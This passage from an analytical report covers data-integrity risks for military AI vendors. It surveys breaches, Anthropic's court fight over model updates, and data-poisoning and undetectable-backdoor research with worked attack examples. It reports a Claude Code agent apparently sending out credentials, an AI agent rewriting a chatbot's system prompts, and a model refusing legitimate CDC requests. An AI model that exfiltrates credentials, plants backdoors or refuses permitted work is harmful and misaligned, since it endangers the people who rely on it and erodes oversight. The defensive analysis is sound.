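where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code from the entry before. If someone later alters entry 500, code 500 no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could simply recompute them all, so the buyer should regularly store the latest code somewhere the vendor can't reach. The method protects entries after the system has written them. It can't show that an entry was true, or that anybody read it.

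Under no-retention terms, the vendor discards each prompt and answer after delivering the answer, which leaves less to steal. But if an analyst gets a false answer in March and someone becomes suspicious in May, investigators will want the exact prompt and the documents the model retrieved. A military that chooses these terms should therefore keep its own logs. It will also mostly have to trust the vendor to discard the data, because an outsider can't easily confirm this.

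### What the big companies promise

Large AI companies publish statements about how they handle customer data, and their statements about training on it sound similar. The OpenAI entry below is the company's 2026 promise for GenAI.mil. The other entries come from the companies' general business terms and documentation as of 2025, and a government contract may replace those terms.

| Company | Published promise | What a buyer should still ask |
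|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps GenAI.mil data in the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models on it | Could the data train a model for government customers only? |
| Anthropic | Does not train models on content from business customers | Does this also bind the partner that runs the model? |
| Google | Does not train or fine-tune models on cloud customers' data without their permission or instruction | Who in the military can give that permission? |
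| Microsoft | Does not train foundation models on customers' prompts without permission, or pass the prompts to OpenAI | Does it store any prompts to check for abuse, and who reads them? |
| Palantir | Leaves ownership of data with the customer, and requires outside model companies not to keep it or train on it | Which data in the system counts as the customer's? |

Palantir's Maven Smart System holds material from data brokers and the open web as well as from military sensors, according to Toh and Mullins, so a promise about customer data could easily leave it unclear whether a commercial location database is covered.

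The five promises mostly cover confidentiality and reuse, so they do not protect against false labels. Vendors also change web pages without notice, so a careful buyer keeps a dated copy and has the important sentences written into the contract.

### What a vendor can see or change on a classified network

The best public evidence on this comes from the two lawsuits Anthropic filed after the Pentagon excluded it. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

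Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in court filings that once the company supplies a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, that copy stays as it is. Anthropic can't log in to it, shut it down or read the prompts. Its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, with no technical means to enforce them. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model and replace the old one. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) adds that any update would need approval from the government and the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services.

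This is the vendor's word, which ranks at the bottom of the table above. But Ramasamy gave it in court against an opponent that ran the networks and had a strong reason to contradict him, and the government produced no evidence that he was wrong. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the lack of access as undisputed. By then the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and their case was now about updates. However, in March the Pentagon had told the court that it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude on their own, which suggests that officials were not yet certain the existing arrangements prevented it.

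The government's argument about updates is stronger. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covers the July hearing, where the government's lawyer, James Harlow, compared Claude with a rifle. He argued that the military can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification, but can't do that with a huge, opaque model. The military also needs new versions all the time, and Anthropic could add a new restriction to any of them without disclosing it. As an example, Harlow cited Claude's refusal of some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

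Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that all frontier models are opaque and that all their developers have privileged access. He added that a real saboteur would have agreed to any contract terms and then done the damage quietly. Judge Rita Lin largely accepted this. She wrote that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that she saw no reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. She set aside the designation before her, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

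A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one, under a broader law. Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the company shapes Claude through the training of each version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority read the law as covering anyone who manipulates how a product works, even for good reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed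 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The courts disagreed much more about the law and the government's motives than about the technology. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to access a running system. On the evidence so far, a vendor in this position can't watch the military's prompts or switch the model off, but it decides what goes into the next version. Mongan's reply is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but the Pentagon now faces the same risk from the companies that replaced Anthropic. Michael worried about "a rogue developer who could poison the model", according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, and any AI company could employ one.

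The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Tests like these should catch a model that refuses ordinary requests, as happened at the disease agency, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. It would help to keep the previous version installed, run the same private tests on both, and make sure operators can switch back without the vendor's help.

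A company that can't read prompts may still learn about operations from people. Washington Technology reports that Anthropic officials learned only afterwards that the military had used their tools to plan the January raid in Venezuela. Media reports in the court record said the company then raised concerns with Palantir, whose software the military was using. Confidentiality terms therefore need to cover what partners tell each other as well as what the servers store.

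Ramasamy's description applies to a model that its developer hands over for others to run. But a contractor both supplies and operates Maven's software, so the buyer should assume that the contractor's staff can see and change a good deal until an export of the user accounts shows otherwise.

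## What known breaches and exposures at vendors show

There seems to be no public case of an adversary altering military data at an AI vendor. In several cases, though, people who should not have had access to the data could probably have altered it. Most of these cases became public because journalists found them or obtained a leak. Nearly all the evidence is American.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

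In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Pentagon cloud systems. Pentagon rules barred these engineers from accessing the data, so Microsoft had them work through Americans with security clearances. These "digital escorts" typed in commands that the engineers supplied, according to ThreatCluster's *Microsoft ‘digital escorts’ reveal crucial US counterintelligence blind spot*. ProPublica found that many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to oversee the engineers' work.

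Suppose an engineer sends a 200-line script to speed up a slow database, and one line also lets an unknown account edit the records. The escort runs it and sees the database speed up. The Washington Examiner's *Experts demand investigation into Microsoft's alleged use of Chinese engineers* (2025) reported that security experts had similar worries about hidden malicious code. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer did this, though after ten years it would be hard to rule out.

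Dudley (2025) reported in *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers* that Microsoft pointed to an internal review process called Lockbox, meant to check that each request was safe. Insight Global, a contractor that provided escorts, said it assessed candidates' technical skills and trained them. But the Pentagon apparently didn't know what it was relying on. ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft had given the department and found no mention of China or foreign engineers, although Microsoft had repeatedly said it disclosed the arrangement. An export of user accounts might have missed the engineers too, if the escorts entered the commands from their own accounts.

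Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems, and the Pentagon began an investigation. In September, the Pentagon barred technology vendors from using staff based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The ban is narrower than Hegseth's statement. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

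### An AI agent on a Pentagon network

The second case also involves an authorized user, but the facts are disputed. On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor at the consulting company Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system held controlled unclassified information, and several intelligence agencies used it. According to *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026), the contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, and the login had administrator rights.

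The agent ran there for two months. It appears to have sent the login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that NIST had flagged as high risk. A flaw in the site could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing passwords.

Accenture said an independent investigation found the allegations "without merit", but did not say who investigated. The Pentagon would not comment. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, so the evidence is weaker than in the Microsoft case, where the company acknowledged the practice.

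If the sources are right, the agent could change the system, because it saved its own code there. Whether anyone else could depends on what happened to the passwords. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the WIRED report, adds that nobody knows whether the outside service kept them. It also says that engineers test some tools on this unclassified network before installing them on isolated classified networks, so a backdoor planted during testing could travel with the tool. The usual automated scans look for programming mistakes and might miss a deliberate backdoor. There is no evidence that this happened.

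WIRED's sources also said that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, though contractors must do so within 72 hours. The founder of a Washington IT consultancy blamed the conflicting pressures that contractors face, since they must deliver quickly and cheaply and may lose work if they admit to an incident. Accenture has Pentagon contracts worth nearly $605 million.

### The Army's battlefield network

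The Army itself found the flaws in its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) fairly early. NGC2, the Anduril and Palantir system that Army officials called a "black box", connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data. In a memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the Army's information office, reported that the prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

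In the Army's NGC2 prototype, any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious flaws, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes Chiulli as saying, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". An adversary might have got in and stayed without anyone being able to tell.

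It is unclear whether every user could edit the data as well as read it. If they could, the missing logs would have been the worst of these problems, because someone could have moved an enemy rocket battery two kilometres on the map without leaving a record of who moved it or when. An officer who doubted the position would have had no edit history to check.

Palantir replied that the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the teams had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. All three had reason to be reassuring, and no independent test of the repairs seems to be public. Still, a prototype is a good place to find such flaws. Anduril had boasted of a working version only eight weeks after it won the contract (BNN Bloomberg,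 2025). Software built that fast will often have gaps.

The Army announced in June 2026 that NGC2 was moving from prototyping to delivery, with Anduril in charge of the shared data layer (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). By August, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army leaders told reporters that they had turned away vendors that could not meet the security requirements (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Turning vendors away is a real change in practice, but every added vendor brings more software for the Army to check.

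### The Air Force's Cloud One

Hackers breached Cloud One, a platform on which the US Air Force runs applications for command and control, logistics, maintenance, weapons tracking and personnel. Stone and Satter (2026) first reported the breach on 27 November in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. The platform runs on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle clouds, and a contractor manages the whole platform. Military AI systems depend on data and hosting of this kind, although Cloud One is not itself an AI product.

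The intruders entered early in 2026, reportedly through an unidentified software flaw, but the Air Force did not discover the breach until the autumn, during an upgrade. ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026) says the discovery delayed software updates and the transfer of applications. SAIC was the platform's main contractor until May, when Leidos took over under a $454.9 million contract, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Neither company has said publicly that it noticed anything during the handover. SAIC declined to comment, and Leidos referred questions about the breach to the Air Force.

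The hackers reached the control plane, the software administrators use to create servers, set permissions and connect storage. Depending on the permissions they gained, they might have been able to give themselves the right to edit a database as well as copy it. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared this access to holding a television's remote control.

Accounts of the damage differ. AP's *New details on the hack of the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the breach was a minor nuisance that touched no classified or mission-critical systems, and that military cyber defenders had dealt with the threat. Rajic called it "pretty significant". Both could be right if the hackers had a great deal of control but did little with it. The source's assurance does not rule out changes to records in ordinary systems, however.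 If someone altered the maintenance history of a few transport aircraft, planning software might schedule flights for aircraft that needed repair.

Rajic then asked how well the military protects its classified systems if hackers can reach less important data so easily. That inference seems weak, since classified networks are separate and have stricter controls. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, made the stronger point that the service "had no way to even track the incident properly". Chaillan has criticised the service since resigning in 2021, so he isn't neutral, but the late discovery supports his claim.

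### Scale AI and Mercor, two suppliers of commercial training data

The known exposures at labelling companies involve commercial data, although some of their clients also supply the military. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had put project documents for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the reporters reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material. Some were marked "confidential". Google's documents included at least seven instruction manuals.

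Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. An editable labelling manual is in some ways more useful to a saboteur than editable labels. If a saboteur added an instruction to a drone-image manual to mark every vehicle under a net as civilian, hundreds of honest labellers might follow it, and checkers using the same manual would approve their work. Google Docs normally keeps earlier versions, so an investigator could probably trace the change, but someone would first have to suspect it.

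After concerns about its use of public Google Docs, Scale AI investigated and stopped staff from sharing documents publicly, according to GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* (2025). There is no evidence that anyone misused the files. Scale also works for the Pentagon, but no military material appeared among the files.

Military data has leaked through the same sort of mistake. In 2017 a security researcher found 60,000 documents from a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency project on an Amazon server with no password (The Hacker News, *US Defense Contractor left Sensitive Files on Amazon Server Without Password*, 2017). The documents included passwords to a government system, so the finder might have been able to do more than read them.

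The breach at Mercor in 2026 started two steps away from the company. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces the attack in stages:

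1. In late March a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free tool that programmers use to scan software for flaws.
2. Through Trivy it got the credential needed to publish new versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to language models.
3. It published two versions of LiteLLM that contained code to steal passwords, cloud logins and keys to AI services.
4. Companies that installed either version, Mercor among them, were exposed to the theft.

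The false versions were online for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ then auctioned what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor has not confirmed how much it lost.

The data stolen from Mercor may include how AI companies choose their training data, how they want it labelled and how they train on it, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Halborn, a security firm, argues that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it. This seems right, because attackers who know what genuine data looks like can imitate it more easily, just as a stolen archive of military reports would help someone forge one.

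The hackers may also have been able to change Mercor's data, since stolen cloud logins often allow changes, but nobody has reported any. GenAI.mil now uses OpenAI's models, so a false example in a commercial training set might eventually influence answers to soldiers. That would take a long chain of events, and there is no sign that it has happened.

An incident at the consulting firm McKinsey shows more clearly what an intruder with write access could do. CodeWall, a security start-up, used an AI agent to break into the firm's internal chatbot, Lilli, in under two hours. SmarterX's *An AI Agent Broke Into McKinsey's Internal Platform in Under Two Hours* reports that the agent could read and write in the live database, which held 46.5 million messages. It could also rewrite 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. By changing a few sentences in those prompts,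 a hostile intruder could have skewed the advice to 40,000 consultants without touching the model or its training data. CodeWall sells security, so it had an interest in a dramatic result, and Lilli is a commercial system. But military chatbots also use system prompts, and a buyer should ask who can edit them.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this in a statement quoted in Fortune (2026). It was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

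Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and urged customers to move critical work out of the region, as Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again later that month.

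Most of the known effects of Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf were on civilians, including bank customers and people who order food or taxis online. The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The strikes give Pentagon officials a good reason to refuse contractors' requests to store government data in the Gulf.

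A drone attack can introduce errors indirectly, by forcing engineers to restore a system quickly from an old copy. If a field hospital opened on Tuesday and the latest surviving copy of the no-strike list dates from Monday, the restored list will omit the hospital until someone adds it again.

### The routes compared

| Route | Case | Data | Could someone have altered it? | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
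| Insider, under a subcontractor's supervision | Microsoft's engineers in China | Military | Yes, through an escort | Journalists investigated |
| Insider | Accenture contractor's AI agent (disputed) | Military | Yes, if the sources are right | Sources told a journalist |
| Weak access controls | NGC2 prototype | Military | Unclear | The Army assessed it, and the memo leaked |
| Software flaw | Cloud One | Military | Possibly, through the control plane | The Air Force found it during an upgrade |
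| Misconfiguration | Scale AI's documents | Commercial | Yes, in some files | Journalists found the files |
| Software dependency at a subcontractor | Mercor | Commercial | Possibly, with stolen logins | Mercor confirmed it |
| Physical attack | Amazon in the Gulf | Mostly commercial, as far as is known | No | Visible at once |

Insiders, here the engineers in China and the Accenture contractor, had the most direct access to military data because a company had arranged or allowed it. Encryption would have done little to stop them, but having a second skilled person check each command might have helped a lot. One bad update to a software dependency can hit thousands of companies, though the attacker has less control over which ones. Shared documents are the easiest weakness to fix, and Scale fixed its own by changing settings.

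Subcontractors can also give intruders access to the models themselves. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity, through an outside contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). The National Security Agency was using Mythos at the time. The intruders could apparently use the model, but nothing suggests that they could change it.

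These cases are a poor guide to how often each route occurs. They exclude incidents that nobody discovered and those that a company or government discovered but kept quiet. Journalists also scrutinize famous companies more closely, so a labelling firm with 30 employees could lose its whole archive without any press coverage.

Even plain theft can take a long time to discover. *Pentagon, FBI personnel-data breaches raise questions* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a Pentagon breach that exposed data on about 3 million people went unnoticed for months. That breach involved personnel data and has no known link to an AI vendor. Thieves sometimes announce themselves, as Lapsus$ did, because they want to sell what they took. Someone who has changed 50 labels wants to stay hidden, and there may be no unusual download to notice because the files stay where they were.

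The absence of known cases is weak evidence that adversaries have not altered military data at vendors. Suppose they have secretly done so ten times, and each case independently has a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With 20 cases, it is about 12 percent. Nobody knows the true chance of discovery, and for a careful attacker it could be well below one in ten.

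## How false training data changes a model, in theory

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers fit the examples as closely as possible. This process does not distinguish false examples from true ones, so anyone who supplies some of the examples gains some influence over the finished model, even without access to its code or weights. NIST (2025) traces the first known attack of this kind, called a poisoning attack, to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic.

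### The attacker's problem

The attacker has to think one step ahead, because the defender trains the model afterwards on a mixture of genuine and false data. Researchers write this as an optimisation on two levels:

choose *P* to maximise *G*(*θ′*), where *θ′* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *θ*)

Here *D* is the genuine data, *P* is the limited set of false examples the attacker can add, and *θ* stands for the model's weights. *L* measures how badly the model fits its training data, which the defender minimizes. *G* measures how well the trained model suits the attacker.

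Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied this problem for a simple method that sorts items into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. Their attacker wants the model to do badly on genuine data. They computed attacks that made predictions worse on most of eight datasets, but struggled to prove that any attack was the worst possible. This difficulty also affects defenders, who would like to know the most damage that, say, 20 false examples could do.

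With a large neural network, checking each guess at *P* would require a new training run. Attackers therefore usually test their attacks on a substitute model trained on similar data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that attacks prepared this way often work on the real target. This gives an adversary another reason to steal a vendor's archive before corrupting it, since the stolen data can be used to train a better substitute.

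### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a program sorts vehicles by one measurement. Its training data has 100 civilian trucks, whose values average 0, and some missile launchers, whose values average 10. The program puts the boundary at the midpoint, 5, and labels anything above it a launcher.

An attacker adds ten false examples that measure 30 and labels them as trucks. The trucks' average rises from 0 to (100 × 0 + 10 × 30) / 110 = 2.73, and the boundary moves from 5 to (2.73 + 10) / 2 = 6.36. A launcher that measures 6 is now classified as a truck, although the attacker never changed the program or any launcher's record.

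A truck at 30 looks odd, so an engineer might add a filter that rejects any "truck" above 15. The attacker can then put the false trucks at exactly 15. Each one pulls the average less, so hiding the launcher at 6 takes more of them:

| Highest value the filter allows for a truck | False trucks needed to hide the launcher |
|---|---|
| 30 | 8 |
| 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 5 | 67 |

With the filter, the attack is still possible but takes more false trucks. That helps the defender, because a bribed labeller who could slip in eight false trucks might well get caught with 67. More genuine data also increases the number needed. With 10,000 genuine trucks and no filter, the attacker would need 715 false ones at 30.

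A limit of 2 would stop this attack completely, because no number of false trucks at 2 can lift the average above 2. But it would also remove genuine trucks, about three in ten of them if their values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The average of the rest would fall to about −2 and the boundary to about 4, so the program would start to call some real trucks launchers, which in a targeting system could be as dangerous as the attack.

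An attacker who knows about a filter can design false data to get past it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) formalises this by adding limits on detectability to the attacker's optimisation problem. For some models, methods such as the one in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) can prove an upper limit on the damage.

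### What the attacker wants the model to get wrong

In general degradation, the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. This is the easiest attack to notice. NIST observes that it usually shows up in standard measures of a model's performance, so an army would probably reject the model or go back to an older one. Either response would still cause a delay, which may be all the attacker wants.

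In a targeted attack, the adversary tries to make the model fail on particular inputs, such as images of one type of launcher. If that type makes up 0.5 percent of the test images and the model gets every one of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, which could easily pass for normal variation. To detect the attack, the defender would have to test each type separately, with enough images of each. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

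*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a model with a backdoor still performs normally on clean data. The attacker's gain *G* therefore has two parts, one for wrong answers when the trigger is present and one for right answers when it is absent.

### False labels and true ones

The simplest way to poison an image dataset is to change only the labels. An attacker can also change both the images and the labels, for instance by adding a stripe to pictures of launchers and labelling them as trucks. A careful second labeller could catch either attack.

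In clean-label poisoning, the attacker manipulates the images but every label is correct, so checking labels does not help. One version works because a neural network first turns each picture into a list of internal features and then classifies the list. The attacker makes tiny changes to a picture of a truck until its features almost match those of one particular launcher. A person still sees a truck and labels it correctly, but the model learns to classify that combination of features as a truck and is then likely to classify the launcher as a truck too.

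An enemy might even do something similar without touching a computer. It could paint white stripes on the roofs of ordinary trucks and drive them for a year where it expects foreign drones to film. Honest labellers would mark them as trucks, and a model trained on the video might learn to classify striped vehicles as trucks. In wartime, the enemy could paint the same stripes on its launchers, and the model might mistake them for trucks. This would be harder than it sounds, because a model that already recognises trucks gains little accuracy from using the stripes. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors, which use correct labels, typically take more poisoned examples than those with false labels. The enemy would also have to guess which video the vendor will use.

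### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The program with one measurement has no room for a backdoor, because any change to its boundary affects every vehicle. Now give it a second input, *s*, which is 1 if the vehicle has a white stripe and 0 if it does not. Keep the boundary at 5, and let the program call a vehicle a launcher when

*x* + *w* × *s* > 5

where *x* is the old measurement and *w* is a weight that training sets. No genuine example has a stripe, so the genuine data has no effect on *w*. The attacker adds striped launchers with *x* = 10 and labels them as trucks. To fit these examples, training has to push *w* below −5. A striped launcher that measures 10 then scores less than 5 and passes as a truck, while every vehicle without a stripe gets the same answer as before.

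In this idealised program, one false example would be enough, whether the dataset had 100 genuine vehicles or a million. Real training methods usually discourage extreme weights, so an attacker would need more false examples. But the principle carries over to large networks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on other examples.

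Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one of every 100,000 inputs. The probability that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

A tester who wanted a 95 percent chance of encountering the trigger would need about 300,000 tests. Even then, the tester might not recognise it. A model that is right 95 percent of the time makes about 500 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 tests, so one more would be hard to notice. If the attacker chooses a pattern that never occurs by chance, random tests won't find it.

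### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A tester can also search for triggers or inspect the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases this can't work either. The attacker in the paper is the company that trains the model. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

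The first method can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer builds a signature checker into the model. If the least important digits of an input are a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who doesn't have the key and can only submit inputs and see the answers can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. But someone who reads the model's weights may well find the checker.

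The second method's backdoor stays hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the initial weights. In one version, the weights vary slightly more than they should in one secret direction, and pushing an input in that direction sets off the backdoor. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that finding such a faint direction among so many possible ones is infeasible. The method covers only two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. Its trigger is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

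These proofs give some support to the government's argument in the Anthropic case that the military can't inspect a model the way it inspects a rifle. They describe models in which no efficient check can find a backdoor, even if the inspector can see every part of the model. They do not show that anyone has built such a backdoor into a large language model.

These results are much less informative about a bribed labeller. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attacks in which the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels. The training procedure has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples of inputs with and without the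 trigger can learn it the same way. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy rule, the attacker and the defender were both right about 90 percent of the time, and with a hard one neither did better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger. An army that has already missed several striped launchers in its drone video could perhaps work out the rule, but an army that has not yet fought its first battle has no examples to learn from. The proof also excludes attackers who tailor the images themselves to a secret key, so it doesn't resolve the question for clean-label poisoning.

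### Attempts to extend or defeat the 2022 result

Three papers from 2026 try to bring undetectable backdoors closer to real models. All three assume an attacker who controls the training process or can edit the finished weights:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in standard image classifiers and covered the changes with random noise. They proved that no efficient test can tell the result from an honest model with similar noise, assuming that the same problem of finding a faint direction is infeasible.
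- Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that honest models don't naturally come with such noise. An inspector might therefore find the noise itself suspicious. Their own backdoor strengthens a direction the model has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have a stronger guarantee, which holds almost completely even against a tester with unlimited computing power. It needs an unusual network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. They also report a flaw in one of the 2022 constructions, where someone without the key can manipulate inputs at least as effectively as the attacker.

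Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can rebuild any network so that the usual training method no longer changes it, which stops a buyer from erasing a backdoor by training the model a little further. But a buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model on drone images would find that it learned nothing, which ought to make them suspicious.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs the suspect model on many random inputs related to the real one and combines the answers, so that a trigger in the original input has little effect. The proof requires the true answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly straight line, and nobody has shown that the answers to a question like "is this a launcher?" do.

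Another approach is to detect the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can do this efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that is easy enough to learn and the attacker can't choose the trigger freely. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for a very broad class of programs. Large neural networks can compute very complicated functions, so the positive result may not do much to protect them.

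### What theory leaves open

The mathematics assumes an attacker who can already add examples or control training. Whether a real adversary can do so depends on who can log in, who labels the data and where the vendor gets it. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that an adversary may not have to breach a classified system. This is plausible for a general model, which learns from public web pages, but less convincing for a closed set of drone images, unless the adversary controls what the drones photograph.

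Some triggers would also be hard to use in the field. The 2022 signature method depends on exact digits in the input. Someone writing a false report can choose every character, but someone painting a launcher can't control the last digit of each pixel's value in a photograph taken from 5,000 metres in changing light. The backdoors with the strongest proofs therefore seem better suited to software that reads files than to software that analyses camera images.

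The formulas also don't predict how a large model will behave. Real training stops before it reaches a perfect fit, and vendors often train in several stages, so later data may weaken what a model learned from earlier poison. The two small programs above also differ in how much poison the attacker needs. To shift an average, the attacker needs a certain share of the data, so a bigger dataset gives some protection. To install a backdoor, the attacker may need only a fixed number of examples, however much genuine data there is. Experiments are needed to show which is closer to the truth for a modern language model.

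## Experiments that poisoned training data

Experiments on backdoors in language models mostly suggest that an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data, and the number is small for simple behaviour. In the best public test on military vehicle detectors, researchers poisoned almost a third of the images and the attack still worked badly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the vehicle dataset was so small that a third of it was also only a few hundred images.

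### 250 documents among billions of words

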